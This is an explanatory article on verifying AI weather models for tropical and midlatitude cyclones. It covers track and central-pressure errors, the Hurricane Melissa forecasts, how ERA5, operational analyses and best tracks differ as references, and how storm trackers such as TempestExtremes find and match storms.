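# Checking AI weather models on cyclones and windstorms: how track and central-pressure errors are measured and what they establish

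## Storm forecasts, AI weather models and the data they are checked against

AI weather models forecast the weather from patterns in decades of past weather data. Older, physics-based models solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Several AI models now beat leading physics-based ones on averages over the whole globe. However, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that global averages can hide poor forecasts of extreme events, so researchers also check the models storm by storm. They mainly use two measurements. Track error is the distance between the forecast storm centre and the real one at the same moment. Central-pressure error is the forecast minus the reference value of the lowest sea-level pressure in the storm, in hectopascals (hPa). Ordinary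 sea-level pressure is about 1013 hPa and a lower central pressure usually means a stronger storm, so a positive error means the forecast storm was too weak.

### One forecast: Hurricane Melissa

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm south-east of Jamaica, drifting at roughly one knot with maximum sustained winds of 60 knots (about 110 km/h). In the US National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster predicted winds of 135 knots within two days and landfall in Jamaica in about three, at the top of Category 4. Category 5, the highest, starts at 137 knots. Roughly 40 of the 50 alternative forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model reached Category 5. The forecaster mentioned this but was not ready to predict Category 5 because the track was uncertain.

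Melissa came ashore near New Hope, in south-western Jamaica, at 17:25 UTC on 28 October. According to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), its winds had peaked at 190 mph (165 knots) and its central pressure had fallen to 892 hPa.

The first of three checks on such a forecast is the storm's position. The official forecast of 25 October placed the storm over the correct island, Jamaica, but had its centre inland a little over five hours too early. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official four-day forecast issued the day before had a position error of only 11 nautical miles (20 km). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did less well. Magnusson and Prates's *Hurricane Melissa* reports that ECMWF's AI and physics-based systems both turned the storm north too early and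 so showed the threat at the wrong end of Jamaica.

The official forecast of Melissa's peak wind speed was 30 knots too low. ECMWF's AI system missed the storm's strengthening, while most of Google DeepMind's 50 forecasts predicted it. An overall judgment of how well AI forecast Melissa therefore means little without specifying the model and the quantity being forecast.

On 25 October the center told Jamaica to finish all preparations that day, and Reinhart counts nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Forty-five people still died in Jamaica. Track and pressure errors alone cannot show whether people could have acted on the forecast, because that also depends on when it arrived, how often similar forecasts had been false alarms, and what people could do in the time they had.

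### Two kinds of storm

Melissa was a tropical cyclone, called a hurricane in the Atlantic and a typhoon in the western Pacific. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm seawater. Water evaporates from the surface and condenses in tall clouds around the centre, releasing heat that warms the core of the storm and lowers the pressure beneath it. More moist air then spirals in. The strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderclouds around a calm eye, and this ring can be tiny compared with the whole storm. On 27 October, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) put the eye at 10 nautical miles (19 km) across, inside a circulation that covered most of the Caribbean west of 70 degrees west.

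Extratropical cyclones, also called midlatitude cyclones or windstorms, get their energy from the contrast between cold polar air and warm subtropical air. As the warm air rises and the cold air sinks, stored energy turns into wind. These storms don't need a warm ocean and are most frequent and intense in autumn and winter. They are often more than 1,000 km across. Their worst winds tend to lie along fronts or in bands well away from the centre, and sometimes in a sting jet, a narrow stream of descending air that can be too small for a weather model's grid. Dacre and colleagues look for a storm's peak wind within 6 degrees (about 670 km) of its centre. The damaging wind can therefore be far from the pressure minimum, and a good forecast of one does not guarantee a good forecast of the other.

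The boundary is not fixed. Melissa itself became extratropical on 31 October, over the cooler North Atlantic.

### Why the track is easier than the strength

A tropical cyclone moves mostly with the wind around it, averaged through a deep layer of the atmosphere. The things that set this wind are large: ridges of high pressure and troughs of low pressure, often thousands of kilometres long. In Melissa's case forecasters expected a trough over the south-eastern United States to open a gap to the north of the storm and pull it sharply north-east. A model with fairly coarse grid cells can represent all of that. (It can still get the track wrong. Melissa sat in weak steering winds, which is one reason Reinhart gives for the wide disagreement between models.)

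A storm's strength depends on much smaller features. In the discussion of 25 October, forecasters predicted rapid strengthening because the water was at 30–31°C and the storm was becoming better aligned from bottom to top, so it seemed to be recovering from the effects of wind shear (a change of wind with height, which can tilt a storm). They also warned that after two days, processes in the inner core, such as the replacement of one eyewall by another, could strengthen or weaken the winds. Most of the AI models in question use grid cells about 28 km wide, large enough to contain Melissa's whole eye.

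Google DeepMind's cyclone model has coarse 28 km grid cells, but its developers' report, *WeatherNext* (2026), states that its three-day intensity forecasts for storms of 2023 and 2024 were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. For years the field had largely assumed that coarse models could not forecast intensity, so it used global models for a storm's track and fine-grained regional models for its strength. The DeepMind model probably does well partly because it learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as from gridded weather, and because it outputs the maximum wind as a separate number, so the grid does not have to resolve the eyewall. The developers call a full explanation an open research question.

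### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

The input is a description of the whole atmosphere at one moment, on a grid. For WeatherNext Cyclones, the Google DeepMind model just mentioned, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, list six quantities (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and the height of each pressure surface) at 13 levels, plus five at the surface, including sea-level pressure. That makes 83 numbers at each of about a million grid points. The model takes in two such states, six hours apart, and one pass through the network produces the state six hours later:

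state(t + 6 h) = f( state(t), state(t − 6 h) )

Here f is the trained network. Its output goes back in as input, giving the state at 12 hours, then at 18, and so on. After 60 passes, the forecast reaches 15 days. Some models take 12-hour steps instead. Any error in an early step also goes back in as part of the input.

During training, the developers adjust the network until its output comes close to the weather data for the next step. The network does not solve equations of motion. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training for ECMWF's model. The model is first trained on past weather to predict a single six-hour step. It is then trained on chains of steps, from 12 hours up to 72, with the average error over the chain as the penalty. This kind of training favours smooth fields, which is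 one reason many AI models forecast storms that are too weak.

Most of these models output maps, where a storm appears only as a dip in pressure or a swirl in the wind, so a separate program called a tracker has to find it. (WeatherNext Cyclones also outputs storm positions directly.) The models also need a starting state, an estimate of the current weather, which in practice usually comes from a physics-based forecasting system. AI models have replaced the physics in the forecast step much more than in estimating the starting state.

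A model like this can produce a single forecast, called deterministic, or a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. The forecasts in an ensemble are its members, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. The 50 Melissa forecasts were an ensemble, and 40 of them predicted Category 5. That means an 80% chance of Category 5 only if, over many storms, events that 80% of members forecast happen about 80% of the time.

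### The main models, and who runs them

- Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, makes single forecasts and in 2023 was among the first AI models to rival ECMWF's physics-based system.
- GraphCast is Google DeepMind's single-forecast model of 2023, with six-hour steps.
- AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, is ECMWF's own model. It comes as AIFS Single and as an ensemble, AIFS ENS.
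- Aurora, from Microsoft, trained on a broad mix of weather and climate data before its developers adapted it to particular tasks. It makes single forecasts.
- GenCast, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, is an ensemble model with 12-hour steps. It starts each step from random noise and refines the noise, over several passes, into a plausible state of the weather.
- FourCastNet 3 is NVIDIA's ensemble model. Earlier versions of FourCastNet made single forecasts.
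- FGN, short for Functional Generative Network, is Google's newer ensemble design. It feeds a few random numbers into the network to make each member different, and needs only one pass per step.

Google's WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 3 all use the FGN design. WeatherNext 2 is a global model. WeatherNext Cyclones ran with 50 members during the 2025 hurricane season and with 1,000 in 2026, and the hurricane center's tables list its ensemble mean as GDMI. Google released WeatherNext 3 in August 2026.

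ECMWF has gone furthest in using such models routinely. AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and AIFS ENS, which has 51 members, followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced both with new versions and stopped its experimental runs of outside models, including Aurora and GraphCast. Many published storm scores are therefore for models that the centre no longer runs.

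The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its own suite of AI weather models on 17 December 2025, as ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reported. The suite includes a single-forecast model (AIGFS), an ensemble (AIGEFS) and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI with physics (HGEFS). The National Hurricane Center, which is part of NOAA, first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. Its forecasters consult them alongside physics-based models, then write the official forecast themselves.

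### What the forecasts are checked against

Nobody has a perfect record of a storm, especially one over open ocean, so checks compare forecasts with a reference. Three kinds are common.

A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather on a grid, made by running one fixed forecast model over decades of old observations so that the method stays the same from year to year. The most commonly used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5, which has grid cells of about 31 km. Most AI weather models were trained on it, even though it underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones.

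A forecast centre starts each forecast from an operational analysis, which is its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and uses the current version of its model, but it includes only the observations that arrive in time.

A best track is a warning agency's record of one tropical cyclone, prepared after the event. It gives the position of the centre, the maximum wind and often the central pressure, normally every six hours. Specialists compile it from whatever observations are available, including satellite images and aircraft measurements. The archive IBTrACS collects these records from agencies around the world.

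A forecast's measured error can change greatly depending on whether it is checked against an analysis or a best track. Magnusson and Prates found that ECMWF's own analyses of Melissa's central pressure were wrong by around 60 hPa after the storm rapidly strengthened, although aircraft had measured it well. If a model had forecast 950 hPa when the real pressure was near 890 hPa, its error would have been close to zero against the analysis but about +60 hPa against the best track.

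### Scores and reliability

A score describes how well a particular set of past forecasts agreed with a particular reference. For example, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN placed more probability near the storm's real position. This is a strong result about position, but it doesn't measure wind, and FGN's peak winds in the same study were too weak. The comparison also excluded 12 of the original 53 storms, because a position score needs enough ensemble members in which a tracker can find the storm, whereas a warning service has to cover those storms too.

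A model is reliable only for a particular use, such as deciding whether to close a port based on its three-day wind forecast. Showing that it is reliable for that use means showing that the errors that matter to the port, including false alarms, are small and rare enough on storms like those the port will face. Good scores are a necessary part of that evidence but are far from sufficient. Google publishes excellent scores for WeatherNext 3 but also warns users in its documentation never to rely on the model as their only source where life and property are at stake.

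A successful forecast of one storm is even weaker evidence. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the AI models settled very early on Melissa's likely track and intensity, but that the traditional models did better in other cases.

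## Choosing the reference: reanalysis, operational analysis or best track

As Melissa's central pressure showed, a forecast's measured error depends heavily on the reference. The references disagree because people make them in different ways.

### How data assimilation builds ERA5

Nobody measures the whole atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, ships, buoys and aircraft measure some quantities in some places, with errors, but a forecast model needs a value in every grid cell. Forecast centres fill the gaps by data assimilation, which Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024), in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*, describe as a repeating pair of steps. A forecast model carries the previous estimate of the atmosphere forward by a few hours, and then new observations correct the result. For a single number the correction looks like this:

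new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the observation is more trustworthy relative to the forecast. (In a real system K is an enormous matrix, so one pressure reading also adjusts the wind and temperature nearby.)

If the model has a storm with a central pressure of 970 hPa, an instrument dropped from an aircraft measures 930 hPa, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 960 hPa, still 30 hPa too high. A low weight is often sensible, because a reading from the middle of the eye is not typical of the grid cell around it. Assimilation systems also discard readings that differ too much from the forecast, since many of those are faulty. If the model has the storm in the wrong place, however, they can discard accurate readings too. Hodges, Cobb and Vidale (2017), in *How Well are Tropical Cyclones Represented in Reanalysis Data Sets?*,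 mention that one reason the US reanalysis NCEP-CFSR may do relatively well on cyclones is that it moves the model's storm to the observed position before using the observations around it.

ERA5 uses an assimilation method called 4D-Var. For each 12-hour window, it searches for the starting state whose short forecast best fits all the observations in that window. An ERA5 map for noon therefore contains information from that evening's measurements. This is harmless in a historical record, but a forecast started from that map uses information from after its start time.

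### Why a compact storm comes out blurred

Each of ERA5's 31 km grid cells has one pressure value for its whole area. Suppose a storm's pressure were 920 hPa at the centre and rose by 1 hPa with every kilometre outward. If the centre were in the middle of a cell, the average pressure over that cell would be about 932 hPa. If it were at a corner where four cells meet, the average over each of the four would be about 944 hPa. Even a reanalysis with perfect information would therefore put this storm's central pressure 12 to 24 hPa too high, and the error would change as the storm moved across the grid.

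Wind is even harder to represent. Hodges and colleagues estimated how far the strongest winds of observed tropical cyclones lie from the centre, and the most common distance was around 50 km, less than two ERA5 cells. A model needs several cells to represent a ring of wind properly. In all six reanalyses they examined, which predate ERA5, the ring was too wide and its winds were too weak. A wide, slow ring of wind balances a smaller drop in pressure, so the pressure drop in these reanalyses was also too small.

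Grid size only partly explains why ERA5's tropical cyclones are too weak. In *How Realistic are Tropical Cyclones in the ERA5 Reanalysis?*, Dulac, Cattiaux and colleagues (2022) found the storms rather weak in both wind and pressure, even for a grid of that size, and found that they lose strength too quickly after their peak. A Japanese reanalysis with a coarser grid represents tropical cyclones better.

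### How far ERA5's storms are from the best tracks

*Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5* (Han, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares storms in ERA5 and JRA-3Q, the Japanese reanalysis with grid cells of about 40 km, with the IBTrACS best tracks for 1979–2024. The same tracker was run on both reanalyses, and a storm counted as found if the tracker placed it within 2 degrees (about 220 km) of a best-track position at the same time. In ERA5 the tracker found 78% of the recorded storms, and 11% of its detections matched no recorded storm. In JRA-3Q the figures were 90% and 6%.

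A fifth of the world's tropical cyclones go undetected in ERA5, but most of these are probably present as lows that are too weak or have the wrong structure to qualify. Hodges and colleagues first searched the older reanalyses for recorded storms without requiring any particular strength or structure, and found about 95% of them in the northern hemisphere and 92% in the southern. After 2000 the figure was about 98% in both.

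Hodges and colleagues measured position differences by averaging the distance between the reanalysis track and the best track over each storm's life. The most common average ranged from about 56 km in the best reanalysis to about 110 km in the worst, and for most storms the average was under 220 km. ERA5 has a finer grid than those older products and probably does better, but even a 50 km difference is large compared with the error of a good forecast. The official four-day forecast for Melissa was off by 20 km, which a reanalysis with a typical error of 50 km could not have confirmed.

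The pressure gap depends heavily on the strength of the storm:

- At the weak end there is little to complain about. Han and colleagues found that storms most often bottom out at 990–1000 hPa in the best tracks, and ERA5 reproduces that peak.
- At the strong end, ERA5 has too few very deep storms. JRA-3Q has the same fault to a lesser degree. In the older reanalyses few storms fell below 940 hPa. Melissa reached 892.

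Wind is worse than pressure. In ERA5 the wind is too low even for storms whose central pressure is about right. Among the older reanalyses, the strongest winds came close to 50 m/s (97 knots) in NCEP-CFSR, so Category 4 and 5 storms did not exist in any of them, and in the weakest product no storm passed 30 m/s (58 knots). A pressure score against ERA5 is therefore less misleading than a wind score, though for an intense hurricane neither is safe. (ERA5 is a better reference for midlatitude storms, which are much larger. *An assessment of Southern Hemisphere extra-tropical cyclones in ERA5 using WindSat* found similar patterns of low-level wind in ERA5 and in satellite data that ERA5 does not use.)

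JRA-3Q does better on a coarser grid partly because its assimilation system uses the central pressure from the best track. The system builds an artificial three-dimensional vortex around that pressure and feeds in values from the vortex as if they were observations. ERA5 does something similar only for 1940–1978, and it takes in each best-track pressure as a single reading. Han and colleagues looked at western Pacific storms from 1951 to 1978 that were undetectable before their first best-track pressure. In JRA-3Q a well-organised cyclone appeared within six hours, which is not how real storms form. In ERA5 the low deepened only modestly.

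JRA-3Q inserts recorded storms, so its agreement with best tracks is not independent evidence that either is right. Its lower rate of false alarms is more persuasive, because inserting recorded storms cannot remove unrecorded ones. Han and colleagues attribute that lower rate to the underlying forecast model.

### What "wind" and "pressure" mean in each source

ERA5 and a best track would differ even if both were perfect, because their values represent different quantities. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues, 2025) lists the main mismatches. An ERA5 value is an average over a grid cell, while a best-track value is an estimate for a point. ERA5 gives the wind at one instant, while a best track gives the maximum sustained wind, which is averaged over a fixed time at a height of 10 metres.

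A model's instantaneous wind is averaged over a grid cell, which removes the gusts that could otherwise make it higher than a time-averaged wind. No exact conversion exists between the two quantities.

The agencies also average wind speed over different periods: US agencies use one minute, the Indian centre in New Delhi uses three, and most others use ten. A longer average gives a lower maximum wind for the same storm. Hodges and colleagues multiplied ten-minute winds by the traditional factor of 1.13 to get one-minute winds, but warned that the right factor differs between open sea, coast and land. With that factor, the Category 5 threshold of 137 knots is only about 121 knots as a ten-minute wind. Overlooking the difference can therefore create or hide an apparent weak bias of 16 knots in the same forecast.

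Benchmarks need a fixed rule for converting between wind definitions. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), a public test set for tropical cyclone forecasts, adopts the US definition and divides winds extracted from AI models by 0.88, so 88 knots becomes 100 knots. This is nearly the same as multiplying by 1.13. It makes the definitions more alike but doesn't restore an eyewall that the grid has blurred away.

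Best-track values are also rounded, winds to the nearest 5 knots and, in the data that Gomez and colleagues used in 2025, pressures to the nearest 5 hPa. A difference of 2 hPa between two models on one storm is well within that rounding. IBTrACS lists values every three hours, but where agencies reported only every six, it interpolates the values in between.

### How uncertain the best tracks are

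Best tracks are the closest thing to a record of the real storm, but their quality varies a great deal. In the Atlantic, aircraft routinely fly through the eye and drop instruments that measure the central pressure. Such flights are uncommon in most other places, where specialists rely mainly on satellite images and the Dvorak technique, which estimates a storm's strength from the pattern and temperature of its clouds. *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (2025) limited its sample to 247 Atlantic storms to reduce the bias that Dvorak estimates might introduce.

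When no aircraft has measured the storm, the pressure in a best track may not be estimated independently of the wind. Hodges and colleagues point out that agencies often calculate one from the other with an empirical formula, and that different agencies use different formulas. In such cases, a model's central-pressure error partly reflects the agency's formula, and the pressure and wind errors for the same storm are not independent findings.

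Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Global tropical cyclone size and intensity reconstruction dataset for 1959–2022* that IBTrACS lacks intensity and outer-size data for more than half of its storms. The agencies also have no common rule for when a storm's track begins, or for whether to include depressions and subtropical storms. Differences between the agencies' records affect scores. When Han and colleagues switched the reference from US winds to those of the officially designated agency in each region, ERA5's false-alarm rate rose from 11% to 14%.

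Older records are missing whole storms. In the eastern Pacific, the best tracks contain about 12 tropical cyclones a year before 1979 and about 18 a year since, and Han and colleagues treat the lower number as a result of poor observation. Some of ERA5's "false alarms", especially around India, may be real storms that no agency recorded. A practical check on AI models would use recent storms and report those with aircraft data separately.

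### Splitting the error in two

The relation between the two references is simple arithmetic:

forecast − observed = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − observed)

Take an invented typhoon with a best-track central pressure of 920 hPa. In ERA5 it is 955 hPa, and an AI model forecasts 960. Then

960 − 920 = (960 − 955) + (955 − 920)

40 = 5 + 35

The forecast looks excellent against ERA5, with an error of 5 hPa, but it is 40 hPa too weak against the best track. The other 35 hPa comes from ERA5's own error and the mismatch in definitions between ERA5 and the best track, so no score against ERA5 can include it.

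Now add a second model, which forecasts 930 hPa for the same storm.

| Forecast | Error against ERA5 (955 hPa) | Error against best track (920 hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 960 hPa | +5 hPa | +40 hPa |
| Model B: 930 hPa | −25 hPa | +10 hPa |

Model B is much closer to the real storm than model A, but scoring against ERA5 makes B's error look five times as large as A's and makes B look too strong when it is actually too weak.

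The identity holds for signed errors and their averages over many storms, but not for absolute errors. Model B's forecast is 25 hPa from ERA5, and ERA5 is 35 hPa from the best track, but the forecast is 10 hPa from the best track, not 60. Adding ERA5's typical shortfall to a published mean absolute error against ERA5 therefore does not give the true error.

An offset between two positions has a direction as well as a distance, so a single number doesn't fully describe it. If the forecast centre is 100 km from ERA5's centre, and ERA5's centre is 50 km from the best track, the forecast could be anywhere from 50 to 150 km from the best track. That uncertainty matters little at long lead times, when track errors reach several hundred kilometres, but in a one-day forecast it can be as large as the error itself.

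The best track has an error too. If the invented typhoon's pressure was estimated from satellite images and could be off by 10 hPa either way, model A is still 30 to 50 hPa too weak, but model B could be anywhere from 20 hPa too weak to exactly right.

### Training and testing on the same reference

For a model trained on ERA5, the target for the invented typhoon is 955 hPa. If the model predicted the real value, 920 hPa, training would penalize it and push it back toward 955. If the developers then score the finished model against ERA5, they use the same target again, and the model scores better for reproducing ERA5's error.

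Testing on years left out of training, the usual safeguard against memorising particular weather, can't help here because ERA5 blurs the typhoons of 2023 in much the same way as those of 2003. Gomez and colleagues concluded in their 2025 study that models trained to imitate ERA5 cannot, for now, directly produce intensities that agree with best tracks. They therefore trained a smaller network to convert the output of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet into best-track wind and pressure.

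A shared reference is also unfair to competing models that don't share it. A physics-based model with a finer grid may forecast a deeper, more realistic typhoon and score worse against ERA5 as a result, as model B did.

Scores against ERA5 are still useful because they measure how well a model has learned the evolution of the atmosphere as ERA5 represents it. ERA5 gives a good representation of the broad winds that steer a storm, which is one reason models trained on it can forecast tracks well while getting intensity badly wrong.

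### Bringing in a second reference

Changing the reference is one way to test whether a good score depends on it. *One2N* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model of the same name. The model takes forecasts from NeuralGCM, a coarse model that combines physics with learned parts, and adds a trained correction on a much finer grid of 0.07 degrees (about 8 km). The developers trained the correction on ECMWF's operational analyses, not ERA5.

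A comparison of One2N with Pangu-Weather used 120 ten-day forecasts from 2023. One2N was trained on operational analyses and Pangu-Weather on ERA5. Measured against the operational analyses, One2N had the smaller error for 1,215 of 1,300 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. Because that reference may have favored One2N, the comparison was repeated against ERA5, which should favor Pangu-Weather if training data gives an advantage. One2N still had the smaller error in most cases.

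The team also used the two references to separate forecast error from reference error. High in the stratosphere, NeuralGCM's forecasts of temperature and pressure-surface height had a large average error. This error had the same sign against both references and was much larger than the difference between them, so it had to come mainly from the forecast. For the invented typhoon, model A's forecast is only 5 hPa from ERA5, but the references are 35 hPa apart, so the ERA5 score can't be used to tell whether the forecast was good.

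Two ECMWF products are not fully independent, because they come from versions of the same physics-based model and share many observations. Comparing a forecast with both could therefore miss a flaw they have in common. Best tracks are a more demanding test, and Tan and colleagues also used them to check the positions of 84 tropical cyclones. At seven days, One2N's median track error was 339 km, against 1,025 km for Pangu-Weather. This margin may somewhat overstate One2N's advantage, because the team ran Pangu-Weather in three-hour steps, which takes 56 passes to reach a week. Huawei also supplies a version with 24-hour steps, which needs only seven. One2N's tracks were almost identical to NeuralGCM's, so the finer grid had added little to them. The storm test covered only position, so it does not show whether 8 km cells gave the storms realistic central pressures.

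### Where the forecast starts

A reference dataset can also supply the forecast's starting state. If a forecast of the invented typhoon starts from ERA5, the storm's central pressure begins at 955 hPa, which is 35 hPa too high before the model takes its first step. A plot of the forecast's error against the best track would show this initial error of 35 hPa, but a plot against ERA5 would start at zero.

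Warning services cannot start their forecasts from ERA5, because its daily updates run five days behind real time (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026, *From ERA5 to ERA6*). The delay doesn't matter to researchers who test a model on past storms, and many of them do start from ERA5.

Forecasts started from ERA5 also benefit from observations made after their start time. ERA5's assimilation windows run from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00, so the analysis for 12:00 draws on observations up to nine hours later. A six-hour forecast from that analysis is for 18:00, but some of the observations behind it were made after 18:00. The advantage should be greatest in the first day and then fade. It is also greatest for fast-changing storms, which warning services most want to forecast correctly.

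Live forecasts start from an operational analysis, which has a finer grid than ERA5 and uses a newer physics-based model. A model trained on ERA5 therefore receives input that differs slightly from its training data. Developers can address this by training the model further on operational analyses. A study that starts every forecast from ERA5 doesn't test how much the mismatch matters or whether further training corrects it. Tan and colleagues started all three of their models from operational analyses, which is closer to real use but may have put the ERA5-trained Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage.

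Best tracks can leak information in the same way. TCBench supplies each storm's initial position and strength from IBTrACS, using values that specialists finalize after the event. A forecaster on duty has only a provisional estimate.

Adrian and colleagues tested whether an AI model could help make its own starting states by using FourCastNet as the forecast model in a simple assimilation loop that ran through 2023. The errors stayed stable all year, even with observations at no more than 1.6% of grid points. But the observations were ERA5 values with a little noise added, and the errors were also measured against ERA5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loop doesn't drift, but it doesn't show how well such a system would locate or measure a typhoon using data from real instruments.

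### ERA6

ERA5's successor, ERA6, is not yet available. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. ERA6's grid cells are 14 km wide. For the imaginary storm whose pressure rises by 1 hPa per kilometre, averaging over a cell of that size would remove about 5–11 hPa of the storm's depth, compared with 12–24 hPa in ERA5.

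ERA6's producers give figures for only one storm, Egon, a winter storm that crossed the English Channel in January 2017. The highest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, compared with a maximum of 32.7 m/s in ERA5 and 38.7 m/s in ERA6, so the shortfall drops from 7.9 to 1.9 m/s. This improvement is encouraging, but it comes from a single midlatitude storm that the producers picked as an illustration. They also report that tropical cyclones were represented better in extended testing, but give no numbers.

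Even when ERA6 is available, models trained on ERA5 will keep forecasting storms that are too weak until someone retrains them. Their scores for intense storms will probably get worse when researchers switch to ERA6 as the reference, even though the forecasts are the same. Once new models train on ERA6, scoring them against ERA6 will again hide the errors they share with the reference, though to a lesser extent.

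| Reference | What it suits | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Large-scale weather over many years; tracks at long lead times, when errors are hundreds of kilometres | The real strength of an intense tropical cyclone; whether a model trained on ERA5 has a weak bias; performance in live use |
| Operational analysis | Forecasts that start from live data; a second opinion on models trained on ERA5 | The real strength of a storm that the analysis itself misjudges, as with Melissa; steady comparisons across years, since the centre keeps changing its model |
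| Another reanalysis, such as JRA-3Q | Whether a result depends on ERA5 in particular | Independent confirmation of best tracks, if its makers fed them in |
| Best track with aircraft data | Position, central pressure and maximum wind of the actual storm | The whole wind field; performance in regions without flights |
| Best track without aircraft data | Position, and large errors in strength | Small differences between models in pressure or wind |

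## Finding each storm and deciding which storms count

Measuring a track error requires a tracker, a program that finds the storm in each forecast map and joins the positions into a track. Researchers also have to decide which storms to score. The choice of tracker and storms can change which of two models looks better.

### Searching the whole map

Many studies of AI models use a free program called TempestExtremes. Bourdin, Fromang and colleagues (2022), in *Intercomparison of four algorithms for detecting tropical cyclones using ERA5*, give its usual settings for tropical cyclones. On maps six hours apart, the search has six steps:

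1. List every point where the sea-level pressure is lower than at the points around it. These are the candidates.
2. Keep a candidate only if the pressure rises by at least 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5 degrees (about 610 km). This is the closed-contour test, and it removes dents in the edge of a larger low.
3. Check for a warm core. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the program measures the thickness of the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure surfaces, high above the storm. Moving outward from the centre, the layer must become about 6 metres thinner within 6.5 degrees (720 km). Most midlatitude storms fail this test.
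4. Where two candidates lie within 6 degrees of each other, keep the deeper one.
5. Join candidates over time. The next position in a track must lie within 8 degrees (890 km) of the last, and the track may have a gap of up to 24 hours.
6. Discard tracks shorter than 54 hours. At ten or more positions, the wind must also reach 10 m/s (19 knots), the centre must be within 50 degrees of the equator, and the ground beneath it must be no higher than 150 metres.

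The thresholds are low because storms are weaker in gridded data than in reality. The closed-contour test requires a pressure difference of only 2 hPa, whereas Melissa's central pressure was about 120 hPa below normal sea-level pressure.

The settings also depend on the time between maps. GenCast forecasts in 12-hour steps, so its developers raised the largest allowed jump to 12 degrees. This limits a storm's speed to about 110 km/h, whereas 8 degrees in six hours allows almost 150 km/h. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast with NVIDIA's six-hourly model ATLAS and used different settings for each. Chalumeau and colleagues instead reduced every model's output to 12-hourly maps so that all the forecasts went through the same test.

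The minimum duration can exclude real storms from short forecasts. If a forecast starts 36 hours before a storm comes ashore and dissipates, the storm has at most seven six-hourly positions. The tracker requires ten, so it detects no storm, however good the forecast was. Researchers can avoid this by joining the storm's earlier, analysed positions to the forecast.

### Starting from a known position

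Forecasters on duty usually know where a storm is, so their trackers can start there instead of searching the globe. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues used this kind of tracker on AI models in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024). It looks for the centre of the circulation near a first guess, using only the winds at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), and checks that the storm is still strong enough to follow. It then extends the storm's recent motion to the next time step to get a new first guess. The team chose this method because one of the older AI models outputs very few quantities, but every model they tested outputs 850 hPa winds.

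Other trackers follow the pressure minimum. In *Pangu-Weather* (2022), Bi, Xie and colleagues looked for the next minimum within 445 km of the last one. *EMFormer* (2026), which introduces another AI model, uses a search radius of 278 km. Over six hours, these limits allow a storm to move at up to about 74 and 46 km/h, respectively. A storm that turns toward the midlatitudes and speeds up can easily exceed 46 km/h, and the tracker then loses it or picks up a different low. A larger radius can let the track jump to a neighbouring storm.

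A tracker that starts from a known position needs no minimum duration, because the storm is known to exist. It can follow a storm through its last day before landfall. However, it can't find storms that have yet to form or false storms that the model produces elsewhere, so it tests only the model's forecasts of where existing storms will go.

A forecast centre's scores are hard to interpret unless it publishes its method. For its seasonal reports, the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone forecast verification* page cites a 2016 paper by Heming that describes both the tracking and the scoring.

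### Matching a forecast track to a recorded one

A search of the whole map produces unnamed tracks, and researchers have to work out which of them, if any, is the storm in question. Bourdin and colleagues compare each detected position with the best-track positions of recorded storms at the same time and pair those less than 300 km apart. If a detected track pairs with several recorded storms, they assign it to the one with the most pairs. A detected track with no pairs is a false alarm, and a recorded storm with no pairs is a miss.

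Two rates summarise the result:

detection rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

A storm may weaken over an island and strengthen again on the other side, so the tracker may record two tracks. Bourdin and colleagues merge them so that the storm counts once. In their method, one position within 300 km is enough for a hit, so a storm detected for two days out of ten counts the same as one detected throughout. For forecasts, a detection rate at each lead time is more informative than a single overall rate.

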